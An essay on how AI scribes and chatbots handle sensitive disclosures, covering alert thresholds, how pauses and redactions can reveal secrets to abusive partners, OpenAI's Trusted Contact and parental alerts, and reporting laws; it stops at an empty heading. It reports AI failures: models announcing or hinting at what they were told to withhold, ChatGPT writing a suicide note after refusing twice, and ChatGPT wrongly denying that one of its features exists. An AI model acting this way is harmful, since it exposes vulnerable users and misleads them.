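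Even if 91% of alarms are false, the number may be tolerable for one doctor. At this base rate, a doctor with 5,000 consultations a year would hear roughly five disclosures and get about 50 false alarms, or one a week. That is a small burden if a false alarm means glancing at a held note. With the English helpline model's false alarm rate of one in seven, the same doctor would get over 700 a year, about three every working day, and would soon stop reading them.

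A scribe could make its flags more reliable by also using information the practice already has about the patient. *Leveraging multimodal machine learning for accurate risk identification of intimate partner violence* describes models that estimate risk from hospital records, sometimes years before the patient seeks help. Given one abused patient and one other patient, the best model would rank the abused patient as higher risk more than 80% of the time. A scribe with access to such an estimate could give more weight to a vague remark when a patient's history included several unexplained injuries. But it would have to search every patient's history for signs of abuse, which conflicts with the aim of protecting privacy. It would also be slower to react to a woman who had never been to hospital.

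### When a flag is good enough to act on

A flag that is probably wrong can still be worth acting on, if a miss does much more harm than a false alarm. Let *p* be the probability that the moment really is sensitive, *C_false* the cost of acting needlessly and *C_miss* the cost of failing to act. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *C_false*, because it does harm only if the moment was ordinary. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *C_miss*. Acting is better when the first is smaller than the second, which works out as:

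*p* > *C_false* / (*C_false* + *C_miss*)

Doctors have long used the same reasoning to decide whether to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. Pauker and Kassirer set it out in *Therapeutic Decision Making* (1975).

If a miss costs 20 times as much as a needless pause, the scribe should pause whenever the probability is above 1/21, or about 5%. A costlier act needs a higher threshold, because a false alarm then does more harm. The costs below are invented, with a needless pause as 1 and a miss as 20:

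| Act | Cost if the moment was ordinary | Act when the probability exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the note for review | 0.25 | 1% |
| Pause | 1 | 5% |
| Delete the only copy of a passage | 10 | 33% |
| Alert someone outside the consultation | 60 | 75% |

If mistakes are weighted this way, what the tool described above should do depends on how common sensitive conversations are. Where one conversation in a thousand is sensitive, 9% of its flags are right on average, which is enough to justify holding the note or pausing but not deleting anything. Where one in a hundred is sensitive, 49% are right, and the rule would allow deletion too. A flag would not justify an outside alert in either setting without a person reviewing it first.

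The rule assumes that acting prevents all the harm from a miss. A pause can't do that if the disclosure is already in the recording. If a pause prevents only half the harm, the benefit falls from 20 to 10 and the threshold rises to 1/11, or just over 9%. The average flag at the lowest base rate, at 8.7%, would no longer justify a pause. Holding the note would still be worthwhile, and it would protect the first sentence as well as the rest.

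A tool's threshold may be unclear. Ma and colleagues' models answered yes or no, so each one applied whatever threshold its training had produced. Momentum's high bar for flagging a meeting reduces false alarms and may suit a sales team, but a clinic seems to need a low one, because holding a note does little harm and missing a sensitive moment could get somebody hurt.

It is also hard to agree on how much each error matters, because a needless pause mostly burdens the doctor, a missed moment mostly harms the patient, and the vendor or the health service usually chooses the threshold. The rule also treats every correctly recognised disclosure as one the patient wants the tool to act on, although some patients want theirs on record.

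## How a pause or a redaction can give the secret away

If an AI tool goes silent only at sensitive moments, anyone who notices the silence can guess that something sensitive came up. Suppose the scribe in the clinic example stops when the patient says that her partner hits her, and starts again four minutes later. If her partner opens her account that evening and finds a transcript that jumps from 10:14 to 10:18, he may well guess what she said, because he knows what he has done.

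### What holding back leaves behind

A gap like this is only one of the traces a tool can leave:

- A blacked-out line shows roughly how much is missing, and the doctor's question just above it ("Is everything all right at home?") may still be readable.
- A spoken or on-screen notice, such as "recording paused", reaches everyone in the room or on the call.
- An alert on a shared phone or tablet may appear hours later, when somebody else is holding it.
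- A note marked "confidential" shows that there is something to look for.

GP practices already face the last of these. High-risk domestic abuse cases in Britain go to a meeting of police, health and other services, which may ask a practice for information about the perpetrator. *Guidance on recording domestic abuse in the electronic medical record* (Feder, Shacklock and Johnson, 2021), which practices around Bath use, tells staff to file this request in his record without any code that relates to abuse. But they must also label it as information that "must not be disclosed to the patient" because doing so could endanger lives. If he saw that label, he would probably guess that the request was about abuse, even without the code.

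Language models can also give a secret away because they often mention what they have removed. *Nothing to See Here* (Zhang, Jiang and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a model that deleted a password from a file and then left a comment repeating it. A scribe could do the same by ending a note with "details of domestic violence omitted as requested".

The researchers found 26,753 requests to revise a draft in public collections of chatbot conversations, and 8.8% of the replies mentioned the change. In the largest collection, 36.8% of replies did so when the user had asked the model to take something out. The researchers then gave six recent models 100 writing tasks in which the user asked for an item and later withdrew it. About half of the replies mentioned the removal, and a reader who saw only the reply could recover the item from about 13% of them. When the researchers told the models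 that the whole reply would go to the recipient, 36.4% of replies still mentioned the removal.

Most of these mentions came before or after the document, so a doctor who copied only the note into the record would leave most of them out. But the 13% probably understates the danger to an abused patient. Saying "I removed the part about her home life" could be enough to put her at risk, whereas "I removed a password" is no use to a thief.

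### What a partner can infer from a gap

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should change someone's estimate. Here it gives:

P(disclosure | gap) = P(gap | disclosure) × P(disclosure) / P(gap)

Suppose that 5% of visits contain a disclosure, and that the tool leaves a gap in 90% of those visits and 2% of the rest. Of 10,000 visits, 500 contain a disclosure, and 450 of those have a gap. Of the other 9,500, 190 have a gap because of a false alarm. So 450 of the 640 gaps, or about 70%, conceal a disclosure. A partner who sees a gap should therefore raise their estimate of the chance of a disclosure from 5% to about 70%.

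In this example, a gap that doesn't hide a disclosure can only come from a false alarm. If the tool never raised false alarms, every gap would mean a disclosure. A designer who improves the detector by reducing false alarms therefore also makes each gap more revealing.

These numbers are invented, and a gap, like one of the tool's own flags, means less where disclosures are rare. If patients made a disclosure at one visit in a thousand, a gap would raise the estimated chance of a disclosure to just 4%. But an abusive partner can start with a higher estimate. Swift and Lito report in *Mitigating the risks of domestic abuse*, an NHS blog post, that about 5% of people aged 16 and over in England experienced domestic abuse in a year, and a man who hits his partner knows that she is one of them. If he already thinks there is a 20% chance that she will tell the doctor, a gap should raise his estimate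 to 92%.

### Adding gaps at random

A designer could supply more innocent explanations by leaving gaps at random. Suppose the tool also picks 30% of all visits by chance and leaves a gap in each. Of the 500 visits with a disclosure, 465 now have a gap. So do 2,983 of the ordinary ones, and the chance that any given gap conceals a disclosure falls to about 13%. The table shows other rates:

| Visits picked at random | Chance that a gap conceals a disclosure | Ordinary visits with a gap |
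|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 2% |
| 10% | 29% | 12% |
| 30% | 13% | 31% |
| 60% | 8% | 61% |
| All | 5% | 100% |

At the 30% rate, about 2,800 more ordinary visits in every 10,000 have a gap, or six for each disclosure the gaps help to conceal. If the tool creates gaps by pausing, some of those notes will be missing the dose of a new drug or the date of a scan. Hiding passages from the online account would do much less harm, since clinicians would keep the full note. But patients would lose access to parts of their own records for reasons unrelated to them, which would be hard to reconcile with their legal right to see their notes.

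The idea of protecting people with deliberate noise comes from survey research. Warner, in *Randomized Response* (1965), wanted people to answer embarrassing questions honestly. His method works as follows:

1. The interviewer hands over a spinner that points to "A" with a known probability *p*, say 75%, and otherwise to "B". Group A might be people who have used an illegal drug, and group B everyone else.
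2. The respondent spins it where the interviewer cannot see.
3. The respondent says "yes" if it points to their own group and "no" if it doesn't, without saying which group that is.

A "yes" might come from a drug user whose spinner pointed to A or from somebody else whose spinner pointed to B, so no one's answer reveals whether that person has used the drug. The interviewer can still work out the share of people who have. If that share is π, the share who say "yes" should be π*p* + (1 − π)(1 − *p*). With *p* at 75%, a survey in which 30% say "yes" implies that 10% have used the drug.

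Warner's method also makes a survey less precise. If half the population belongs to group A, a survey with this spinner needs about 400 people to be as precise as an ordinary survey of 100 in which everyone tells the truth. At *p* = 50%, the answers contain no information.

Random gaps in medical notes are a worse tradeoff than Warner's method. Warner's interviewer wants only a total and can correct for the noise across hundreds of answers, but the next doctor needs to know about one patient and can't calculate what is missing from her note. Warner's respondents also use the spinner themselves, so they can see that it protects them. Random gaps protect the patient only if her partner knows about them and believes they are random.

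Random gaps also protect her less over time. Suppose she talks about the violence at every visit. One gap would put the chance at 13%, but gaps at three visits in a row would put it at about 58%, because random gaps seldom occur three times in a row. The random gaps would also have to look like the real ones. A four-minute gap just after a question about home is hard to pass off as random if all the others interrupt a discussion of blood pressure.

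The man who started at 20% would still reach about 43% after a single gap, and he doesn't need to be right, or even fairly sure, to demand an explanation.

### Other people do read these records

There is better evidence that parents read adolescents' records than that abusive partners read their victims' records. *Assessment of Prevalence of Adolescent Patient Portal Account Access by Guardians* (2021), by Ip, Yang and colleagues, examined 25,642 messages from 3,429 accounts at three American children's hospitals. The researchers used software to look for signs that a parent or guardian had written a message, such as the phrase "my daughter" or a guardian's signature. After correcting for the software's errors, they estimated that guardians used 64%, 70% and 76% of adolescents' accounts at the three hospitals.

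The study covered only accounts that had sent at least one message, so the figures may not hold for all adolescents, but it also could not detect parents who logged in and only read. Many of the parents probably meant no harm, since staff may have given them their child's login by mistake or the child may have shared it. In a small sample at two of the hospitals, accounts that guardians used were less likely to contain adolescents' messages about subjects such as contraception or mental health. Teenagers who knew a parent could look may have avoided these subjects, though the study did not rule out other explanations.

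Hagström, Blease and colleagues (2025), in *Pediatric oncology healthcare professionals' attitudes to and awareness of regulations*, interviewed 13 staff who treat children with cancer in Sweden. Some described cases in which controlling parents had read their daughters' records without consent.

The direct evidence about partners is mostly one case that a GP recalled to Blease and colleagues. The lack of reported cases is not very reassuring, because a victim may not know that her partner has looked at her record, or may be unable to tell anyone. Refuge urges survivors to ask their GP to remove online access, and to consider deleting the NHS App if it is safe to do so. That condition is sensible, because a partner who checks a survivor's phone might notice that the app is gone.

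Nobody seems to have measured how often people notice gaps in these records, or what they conclude from them.

### To mark or not to mark

A visible omission in a patient's notes may reveal her secret to her partner, but the next doctor may be misled if nothing marks the gap. Clinicians have tried to avoid both problems with marks that only colleagues will understand. *Juggling confidentiality and safety* reports interviews with 54 GPs and practice nurses in England about a fictional patient whose partner had punched her. One GP said they would sometimes write "marital problems ???" to remind themselves. Another described putting "cause for concern" in the partner's record, with the number of the victim's record beside it. Others would warn colleagues by email and keep the matter out of the notes.

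A code of this kind fails if the partner works it out, and a doctor at another practice who has never seen it won't understand it. Emails aren't passed on when a patient moves. One of the Swedish doctors said that staff now pass on some important information on paper because families can read the record, and called this a risk to patient safety. Vaguer wording also keeps information from other clinicians. A mental health professional interviewed for *Impact on patient-provider relationship and documentation practices* advised against writing "molested by stepfather", and would say only that it happened "in the family", so the next clinician would not know whom to keep away from the patient.

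NHS England has chosen not to mark what a practice hides from the patient's view of the record. According to its *Supporting victims and survivors of domestic or sexual abuse*, it "should not be obvious" that anything has been hidden. But because GP software hides the whole consultation, an abusive partner who drove the patient to the surgery on Tuesday may notice that there is no entry for Tuesday. He could then make her ask the practice to restore it, as any patient can.

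Practices can also refuse or switch off online access entirely. *Online services* (2015), an older guide for GPs on coercion, describes a hypothetical practice with a policy of refusing access to patients it knows are victims. This keeps the abuser out of the patient's notes, but if everyone else the two of them know can log in, the refusal may make him suspicious.

Clinicians can often notice unmarked omissions, though they can't tell what is missing. In *Behavioral Health Professionals' Perceptions on Patient-Controlled Granular Information Sharing (Part 2)*, Ivanova, Tang and colleagues (2022) showed 28 American mental health staff a real patient's record without telling them that it left out items the patient had chosen to withhold. In 26 of the 32 relevant statements in the discussion, participants recognised that something was missing. One participant would have asked why a patient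 with schizophrenia had no antipsychotic listed.

A doctor can suspect that a drug is missing from a record because the diagnosis implies it. Nothing in a note about headaches implies violence, so a doctor would be much less likely to suspect that a disclosure of violence was missing. The other six statements came from people who didn't notice or weren't sure, and who said they were used to incomplete records. Participants also worried about safety, since some combinations of drugs can kill.

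A visible mark in a patient's record can also help the patient get care. Dowrick, Dixon and colleagues (2026), in *How do digital access and remote consultations in primary care impact patients*, say that discreet flags let known victims bypass complicated triage, but warn that other people might see the record. The mark therefore belongs where clinicians will see it and the patient's partner won't.

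### Two versions of the record

Keeping a full record for clinicians and showing a shorter one in the patient's account largely resolves this dilemma. One of the Swedish nurses wished for this, but called it perhaps "utopian". English practices already have a crude form of it, because NHS England forbids them to delete what they hide.

An AI scribe could do better by drafting two entries per visit. The visible entry would cover the headaches, the blood pressure reading and the follow-up appointment. The hidden entry would contain the disclosure in the patient's own words and a note for clinicians that the visible entry is incomplete. A partner would see a plausible record of an ordinary appointment, with no noticeable gap.

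The scribe should draft the visible entry from a transcript that no longer contains the disclosure. Asking a model to write around a secret is riskier, because the model may announce the omission, and the secret can also influence what it writes. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked them for a story. The word never appeared in the stories, but when a second model was shown two of them and asked which one went with a particular word, it chose correctly up to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

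Telling the models to avoid every related theme made most of them overcompensate. One model hiding the word "patience" wrote about a man who smashed a plate and drove too fast. A medical note leaves far less room for invention than a story, and a suspicious partner is unlikely to run this kind of test. Still, a model that never sees the disclosure can't give it away by avoiding it.

Keeping two versions of a summary also fails if the wrong person sees the full one. A receptionist might print the full summary for the patient to take to hospital, or the patient's partner might read it on the doctor's screen. *Perspectives on Swedish Regulations for Online Record Access Among Adolescents* recommends letting adolescents choose what to conceal, but a parent who logs in as the teenager might see those choices too.

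### Leaving the same things out for everyone

If no patient's online summary ever mentions violence, a partner who reads one can't learn from the omission whether the patient disclosed any. The omission is equally likely either way, so by Bayes' rule, a partner who thought there was a 5% chance of a disclosure before reading the summary should still think so afterward.

A fixed format with a few short headings would probably work best for the summary. In Holtzman and West's tests, short jokes didn't reveal the secret, because several models told the same stock joke whatever the secret was. The summary would also have to leave out things that follow from a disclosure, such as a referral to a domestic violence service.

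The same approach could apply to pauses. If a doctor stopped the scribe in every visit to ask about home life and wrote up that part by hand, the pause would not single anyone out. This would take a few minutes per visit but lose much less information than random gaps would. It would not help a patient who raised the subject at some other time.

Swedish access rules show a drawback of treating everyone the same. Parents can read a child's record online until the child turns 13, and the child gains access at 16. In between, neither can normally log in. A closed record therefore reveals nothing about any particular 14-year-old, but the parents of a 14-year-old with cancer can't look up test results. Only 10% of the staff Hagström and colleagues surveyed thought this gap was good. Families can apply for an exception. This helps parents but weakens the protection, because a refusal might make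 them wonder why.

### Notices that only the patient can see

The patient should know what the scribe has hidden, but her partner may see a notice on her phone before she does. Microsoft Teams limits its alerts to the presenter and organiser, which works because it can match each screen to a participant. A chatbot on a shared tablet can't reliably tell who is using the device. If it replies "I won't save that", the reply may stay in the chat history, where her partner could find it.

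The NHS standard that Swift and Lito describe asks designers to let people track changes to their privacy settings, including changes made by carers. Such a log could help a woman discover that her partner has changed a setting, but it could equally show him that she has.

As with the draft note, it is safer for the doctor to tell her before she leaves the room. If they can't talk safely, NHS England lets the GP hide the entry first and discuss it later. Once she knows what the visible entry contains, she can give her partner an account of the appointment that matches it.

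## When an assistant tells someone else

When an assistant pauses, redacts or holds back a note, it stops what Nissenbaum calls a flow of information, so fewer people learn the secret. Alerting an outsider starts a new flow and tells the secret to one more person, often someone the speaker never had in mind.

An alert is also much harder to take back, since nobody can make a mother forget a message saying her son has been talking about suicide. Even an accurate alert can do harm. If the scribe in the clinic example recognised the violence and notified the police, officers might knock on the door that evening while the patient's partner was at home. This is why, with the invented figures used earlier, an outside alert needed 75% confidence and holding a note only 1%.

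But staying silent can also do irreversible harm. If someone is about to kill themselves or another person, the chance to prevent a death may justify the risk of a needless alert. The alerts chatbot companies have built so far are therefore mostly about suicide and violence towards others.

### How Trusted Contact works

In May 2026, OpenAI began offering ChatGPT users an optional feature called Trusted Contact. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) and a help page, OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, describe how it works:

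1. The user, who must be an adult, opens the settings and names one other adult.
2. ChatGPT sends that person an invitation explaining the role. The feature becomes active only if they accept within a week.
3. Automated systems monitor the user's conversations for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. If they detect any, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. It also encourages the user to get in touch with the contact first, and suggests ways to begin.
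5. A small team of trained people reviews the conversation. OpenAI tries to do this in under an hour.
6. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact gets a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in ChatGPT. It says that the user discussed suicide in a way that may be concerning, and asks the contact to check in. It includes no transcript or details of the chat.

This design answers several objections to assistants acting unasked. The user chooses the recipient in advance, so the alert follows the user's own preference and hardly counts as paternalism. OpenAI also promises to warn the user that an alert is possible before any person reviews the conversation.

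As with proxy access, the choice of contact can go out of date. If the patient in the clinic example named her partner before he became violent, and now tells ChatGPT that living with him makes her want to die, he may get the alert. The alert wouldn't mention the violence, but he would probably demand to know what she had said. She can remove him in the settings, but OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* indicates that contacts are notified when they are removed.

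The contact also has a difficult job. OpenAI advises contacts to find a private moment, ask plainly about suicide, and call emergency services if the danger seems immediate. The short message protects the user's privacy, but a friend can't tell from it whether to call tomorrow or drive over now. The reviewers know more but have never met the user. OpenAI stresses that the feature is not an emergency service and a contact may not be reachable right away.

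### Finding the feature

An optional safeguard protects only people who know about it. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (September 2026), Rhitu Chatterjee reports that she had never received a notice about Trusted Contact, and neither had her editor or several other users they asked. When a colleague opened a new account on her phone, ChatGPT asked her to pick a voice but did not mention the feature.

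When the colleague asked directly about Trusted Contact, ChatGPT replied, "Maybe you're thinking of another app". It did not acknowledge that the feature existed until Chatterjee insisted. OpenAI told NPR that the feature did not yet work in voice conversations, and that in typed conversations ChatGPT "may" suggest setting it up when it detects suicidal thoughts and significant distress. A time of such distress is a poor moment to ask someone to fill in a form, and the contact then has up to a week to accept.

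Setting up the option seems to be easier than finding it. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention charity, found the steps simple but thought they might have been harder to follow if she had been very upset. In focus groups she and her colleagues held, people with experience of suicidal thoughts had wanted something like this that they could set up while thinking clearly. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, would ideally offer it to everyone before any emergency.

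OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. It has also shared no data on whether the alerts help anyone (Chatterjee, 2026, *She turned to ChatGPT during a mental health crisis*).

### Alerts to parents

Trusted Contact extended a system that OpenAI had introduced for teenagers in September 2025. A parent and a teenager can link their ChatGPT accounts if both agree. If OpenAI's systems and reviewers then find signs of acute distress, the company alerts the parent, who does not see the conversation. The teenager can unlink the accounts, but the parent gets a notice.

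The process is much the same for adults and teenagers, but teenagers have less choice about who is told. An adult can name a friend, a sister or nobody. A teenager can link only to a parent or guardian, and may agree because that is the condition for using ChatGPT. There are good reasons to tell parents. They are responsible for their children, can take them to a doctor and can lock away things that might be dangerous. Most would also want to know if their child was suicidal.

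Some teenagers are in distress because of their parents. A boy whose father beats him, or a girl who expects her parents to throw her out if they learn she is gay, may have confided in a chatbot because it was not a parent. Even an alert that mentions only possible distress could lead the parents to interrogate their child. OpenAI's reviewers can look in the conversation for signs that the parents are the cause, but the teenager may not have mentioned it.

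A randomised experiment suggests that even limited exceptions to confidentiality make some teenagers less willing to return to a doctor. Ford and colleagues (1997) had 562 Californian high school students listen to a recording of a doctor's appointment and imagine themselves as the patient. When the doctor promised complete confidentiality, 72% said they would return for another visit, compared with 62% when the doctor explained the exceptions. The students were only imagining the visit, and most in both groups said they would return. But the teenagers deterred by the exceptions might include some of those with the most to tell.

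### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died by suicide in February 2025. According to NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), she had hidden how bad things were from her parents and her best friend. Her mother, Laura Reiley, said that Sophie's "flesh and blood therapist had no idea that she was suicidal." Months after Sophie's death, the friend asked to look at her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, which had been acting as a therapist called Harry.

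ChatGPT seems to have recognised that Rottenberg was in danger. When she told it about her suicidal thoughts, it urged her to talk to a therapist and to call 988, the American crisis line. She also asked it to write her suicide note. Chatterjee reports that it refused twice and wrote the note the third time. A friend who received that request would almost certainly have called someone.

This is the most persuasive case for telling someone. ChatGPT had information that could have led Reiley's family to act, and it passed none of it on. Reiley does not believe that ChatGPT caused her daughter's death, but she thinks that without it her daughter would probably have shown more of her distress to the people around her and "might be alive today".

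It is less clear that an alert would have saved her. Trusted Contact did not exist then, and Rottenberg would have had to nominate someone while she was hiding her thoughts from everyone close to her. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, told NPR that people seriously considering suicide tend to believe they are a burden on others, and that she is unsure a chatbot can overcome this. An alert that did not need Rottenberg's agreement would have avoided the problem, but she might then have told ChatGPT nothing, since she may have been open with it only because it did not alert anyone.

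Wilcox instead wants AI companies to work with existing crisis services, so that a counsellor from 988 could join a conversation as soon as a user begins to talk about suicide. That would still bring in another person, but one who is trained for the job and doesn't know the user's family, employer or partner. It would also avoid asking a friend to judge the risk from a two-sentence message. The user could close the window, but they could also ignore a friend's call.

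### How many people are at risk

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its active users have conversations in a given week that include "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". That was about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users it then claimed. NPR got more than 1.35 million by applying the same percentage to a later figure of 900 million users, assuming that the rate had not changed. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure.

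These numbers are a reason to act, but they also show why alerting people automatically would be reckless. The hypothetical tool from earlier catches 95% of real cases and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Used on 900 million people a week, it would correctly flag about 1.3 million and wrongly flag about 9 million. If each flag took five minutes to review, OpenAI would need more than 21,000 full-time reviewers. A "small team" can manage only because most users have no trusted contact and because the systems presumably flag far fewer conversations, which means missing more people at risk.

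### When people expect a report

American law has for decades required professionals to report certain disclosures, and research on those rules is the best available guide to what people do when a confidant may tell someone else. All states require some professionals to report suspected child abuse. Many also require health workers to report certain injuries to the police, and in some states this covers injuries from domestic violence.

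*The Impact of Mandatory Reporting Laws on Survivors of Intimate Partner Violence* (Lippy et al., 2020) surveyed 2,462 survivors who had contacted the US National Domestic Violence Hotline. Over a third had at some point not asked someone for help because they were afraid the person would have to report what they said. Professionals' warnings that they might have to make a report often kept survivors from getting the support they needed. Most of those whose disclosure had led to a report said the report made their situation worse.

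The respondents had all sought help from a hotline, so the survey may have missed people whose problems a report had solved and people too frightened to contact anyone. It also can't show how many deaths reports prevented. But it is a serious warning for chatbots, because fear of being reported also affects people who would never be reported. A woman who has heard that ChatGPT "tells people" may not know that Trusted Contact is optional and covers only suicide.

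The finding about warnings applies to the fourth step of Trusted Contact, which tells users that OpenAI may notify their contact. Telling them is much fairer than notifying the contact secretly, but the warning comes after the disclosure, and some users may be vaguer next time because of it. Professionals face the same dilemma, and many explain the limits of confidentiality before the conversation starts.

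Some survivors support reporting. Rodriguez and colleagues (2001) surveyed 1,218 women in emergency departments in California and Pennsylvania. Of those whom a partner had abused in the past year, 56% supported requiring doctors to report such injuries to the police, compared with 71% of the other women. Most of those who opposed the requirement would have accepted a report made with the patient's consent, which is a good argument for making alerts optional.

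Reporting rules may also backfire when the danger is to someone else. After the California Supreme Court ruled in *Tarasoff* (1976) that therapists have a duty to protect people whom their patients threaten, many states passed laws about this duty. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared homicide rates across states and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5%. One explanation is that patients stop talking about violent thoughts, or therapists avoid patients who have them. This is a single statistical study, and states that passed such laws may have differed in other ways. Its estimate is a reason for caution but doesn't prove that warnings lead to more deaths.

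### The father and the photographs

Automated reports can also go badly wrong. In February 2021, a father in San Francisco noticed that his toddler's genitals were swollen. A nurse asked for photographs before a video appointment, so he took some on his phone, which automatically copied them to his Google account. The doctor prescribed antibiotics and the boy recovered. Kashmir Hill reported the case in the New York Times in 2022.

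Two days after the father took the photographs, Google disabled his account for harmful content. Its software had flagged the photographs as possible child sexual abuse material. Google reported him to the American clearing house for such material, which passed the report to the police. He lost his email, his contacts, years of family photographs and, because Google was also his phone company, his phone number. The police used a warrant to obtain his searches, location history, messages and files.

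The investigator concluded that no crime had occurred but could not reach the father, because his phone number and email address no longer worked. The father then sent Google the police report that cleared him, but the company refused to restore his account.

American law requires companies to report apparent child abuse images that they find, and such reports have led to the rescue of children. One case is not enough reason for Google to stop, but this one shows a limit of human review, which companies offer as the main safeguard against false alarms. Google told the Times that people review what its software flags before the company reports it. Here, a reviewer would have seen the same photographs as the software and known nothing about the nurse's request. Someone reviewing a conversation about suicide may similarly be unable to tell whether the user is in danger or drafting a novel.

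The consequences of a false alarm depend heavily on what the recipient can do. An alert to a friend would have harmed the father much less, because he could have explained the photographs in a phone call, whereas Google and the police followed procedures that he could not see or interrupt.

### Tumbler Ridge and the police

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school, and then killed herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account more than seven months earlier. After the killings, whether a chatbot company should call the police became a political question in Canada.

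O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, gave OpenAI's version of what happened in a letter to Canada's AI minister. An automated system detected the account in June 2025, and human reviewers considered whether it broke OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but found no "credible and imminent planning" that met the company's threshold for a referral. The Wall Street Journal reported that about a dozen employees had debated what to do about her descriptions of gun violence.

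After the ban, she used a second account. OpenAI has a system to catch people who return after a ban, but it found this account only after her name became public. The ban therefore stopped her from using one account, but it didn't warn anyone or end her use of ChatGPT.

In September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California. The province asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP", Canada's national police, "could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). It also alleges that OpenAI's leaders overruled the safety team's recommendation to call the police. No court has decided either claim. British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). Without it, outsiders cannot judge how alarming the conversations were.

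Information that has come out since makes the province's claim plausible but far from certain. The police had already answered several mental health calls about the shooter and had once taken guns from the home, which they later returned. A report from OpenAI could have shown them that she was a danger to others as well as to herself, and might have affected decisions about the guns. But American prosecutors allege that, between November 2025 and the day of the shooting, she discussed preparations for the attack with a man she had met online. If most of the planning happened then, reviewers in June may have seen violent scenarios but no plan.

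Reviewers see many such scenarios, and most of the people who write them will never hurt anybody. A low threshold for reporting to the police would send officers to the homes of novelists, angry teenagers and people with intrusive thoughts. A visit from armed police can be dangerous for someone in a mental health crisis, and for an undocumented user it could lead to deportation. These visits are rare if the threshold is high, but reviewers will then miss some people who go on to kill.

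OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for referral. O'Leary writes that the company made its criteria more flexible before the letter, because a user planning violence may never mention the target, the means and the timing in a chat. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new rules, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. The company also promised direct contact points with Canadian police, better detection of people who return after a ban, and periodic reviews of the thresholds its automated systems use.

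The promise to refer that account is less informative than it sounds, because any company can adjust its criteria to catch a case whose outcome it knows. Judging the new criteria also requires knowing how many other accounts they would refer and how many of those users were dangerous, and the letter gives neither figure.

In August 2025, OpenAI said that it might refer imminent threats to other people to the police, but was not referring cases of self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy. This roughly follows Mill's distinction between harm to others and harm to oneself. It also makes practical sense, because a friend can often help someone who is suicidal but can do much less about someone who is armed. But when OpenAI launched parental alerts a month later, it said it was working out when to contact emergency services if a teenager's life was in imminent danger and it could not reach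 a parent.

### What the law requires

American laws on chatbots and suicide mostly concern what the chatbot tells the user. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, forbids operators to offer a companion chatbot without a protocol for preventing it from producing content about suicide or self-harm, including by referring users at risk to a crisis line. Operators must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made, without identifying anyone.

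Neither law requires a company to tell a relative, a doctor or the police. Both were written for companion chatbots, which simulate a relationship, and lawyers can argue about how far the laws cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT.

Canada may go further. Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act, would require chatbot services to have crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). The bill would also create a regulator that would issue guidelines on when services should notify the police that someone may be about to commit a serious act, according to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*.

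The government introduced the bill in June 2026, and it is not yet law. A House of Commons committee was still holding hearings on it in early December. Marc Miller, the responsible minister, cited Tumbler Ridge when he appeared before the committee. *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026) predicts changes to the bill. The law professor Michael Geist told the committee that the bill leaves many issues to later regulation (*Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, 2026). For police referrals, the most important issue is the threshold, and the guidelines would come only after the bill had passed.

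Critics worry about the bill's incentives. An Epoch Times opinion piece objects to making chatbot companies go-betweens for users and the police, and points to unclear duties backed by penalties of up to 3% of global revenue. The federal Department of Justice's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages.

Even people who want more referrals have reason to worry about incentives. A company that fears a large penalty for missing a killer, and expects none for reporting someone harmless, such as a novelist, will report too many people. Guidelines could correct for this by requiring companies to publish how many users they report and how many of those reports the police found groundless. This would also provide the figures missing from OpenAI's letter.

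## How an assistant could be trained to hold back

ChatGPT's memory is the best available test of whether a company can train an assistant to hold back, because OpenAI has published what it wanted ChatGPT not to remember, and users can download what ChatGPT stored. Two audits of those downloads found that most memories were harmless, but some contained drug regimens, passwords and details of domestic violence. ChatGPT had saved nearly all the memories without being asked.

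### OpenAI's policy on memory

OpenAI began testing ChatGPT's memory feature in February 2024. In *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), the company said it was taking steps to "steer ChatGPT away from proactively remembering sensitive information, like your health details", unless the user explicitly asked. This is a clear case of holding back without being asked, and a user who wanted such details remembered could override it with one sentence.

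The current help page, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, doesn't make this promise. It warns that "Sensitive information can appear in Memory if you share it with ChatGPT", and advises users to review their settings or use a temporary chat, which doesn't create memories. OpenAI may still train ChatGPT to avoid storing health details, since a help page doesn't fully describe its training. But a user who relies on the page has to think of these precautions before the conversation starts.

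In 2024, ChatGPT's memory was a list of short notes. Since April 2025, ChatGPT has also been able to use past conversations, and its help page now also lists files and connected apps such as Gmail. Even if ChatGPT doesn't save a note about a violent partner, the conversation stays in the user's history, and a later answer could draw on it. The "Don't mention this again" option makes ChatGPT less likely to bring something up but doesn't delete the original. Training therefore has to cover what ChatGPT brings up as well as what it saves.

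### What two audits found

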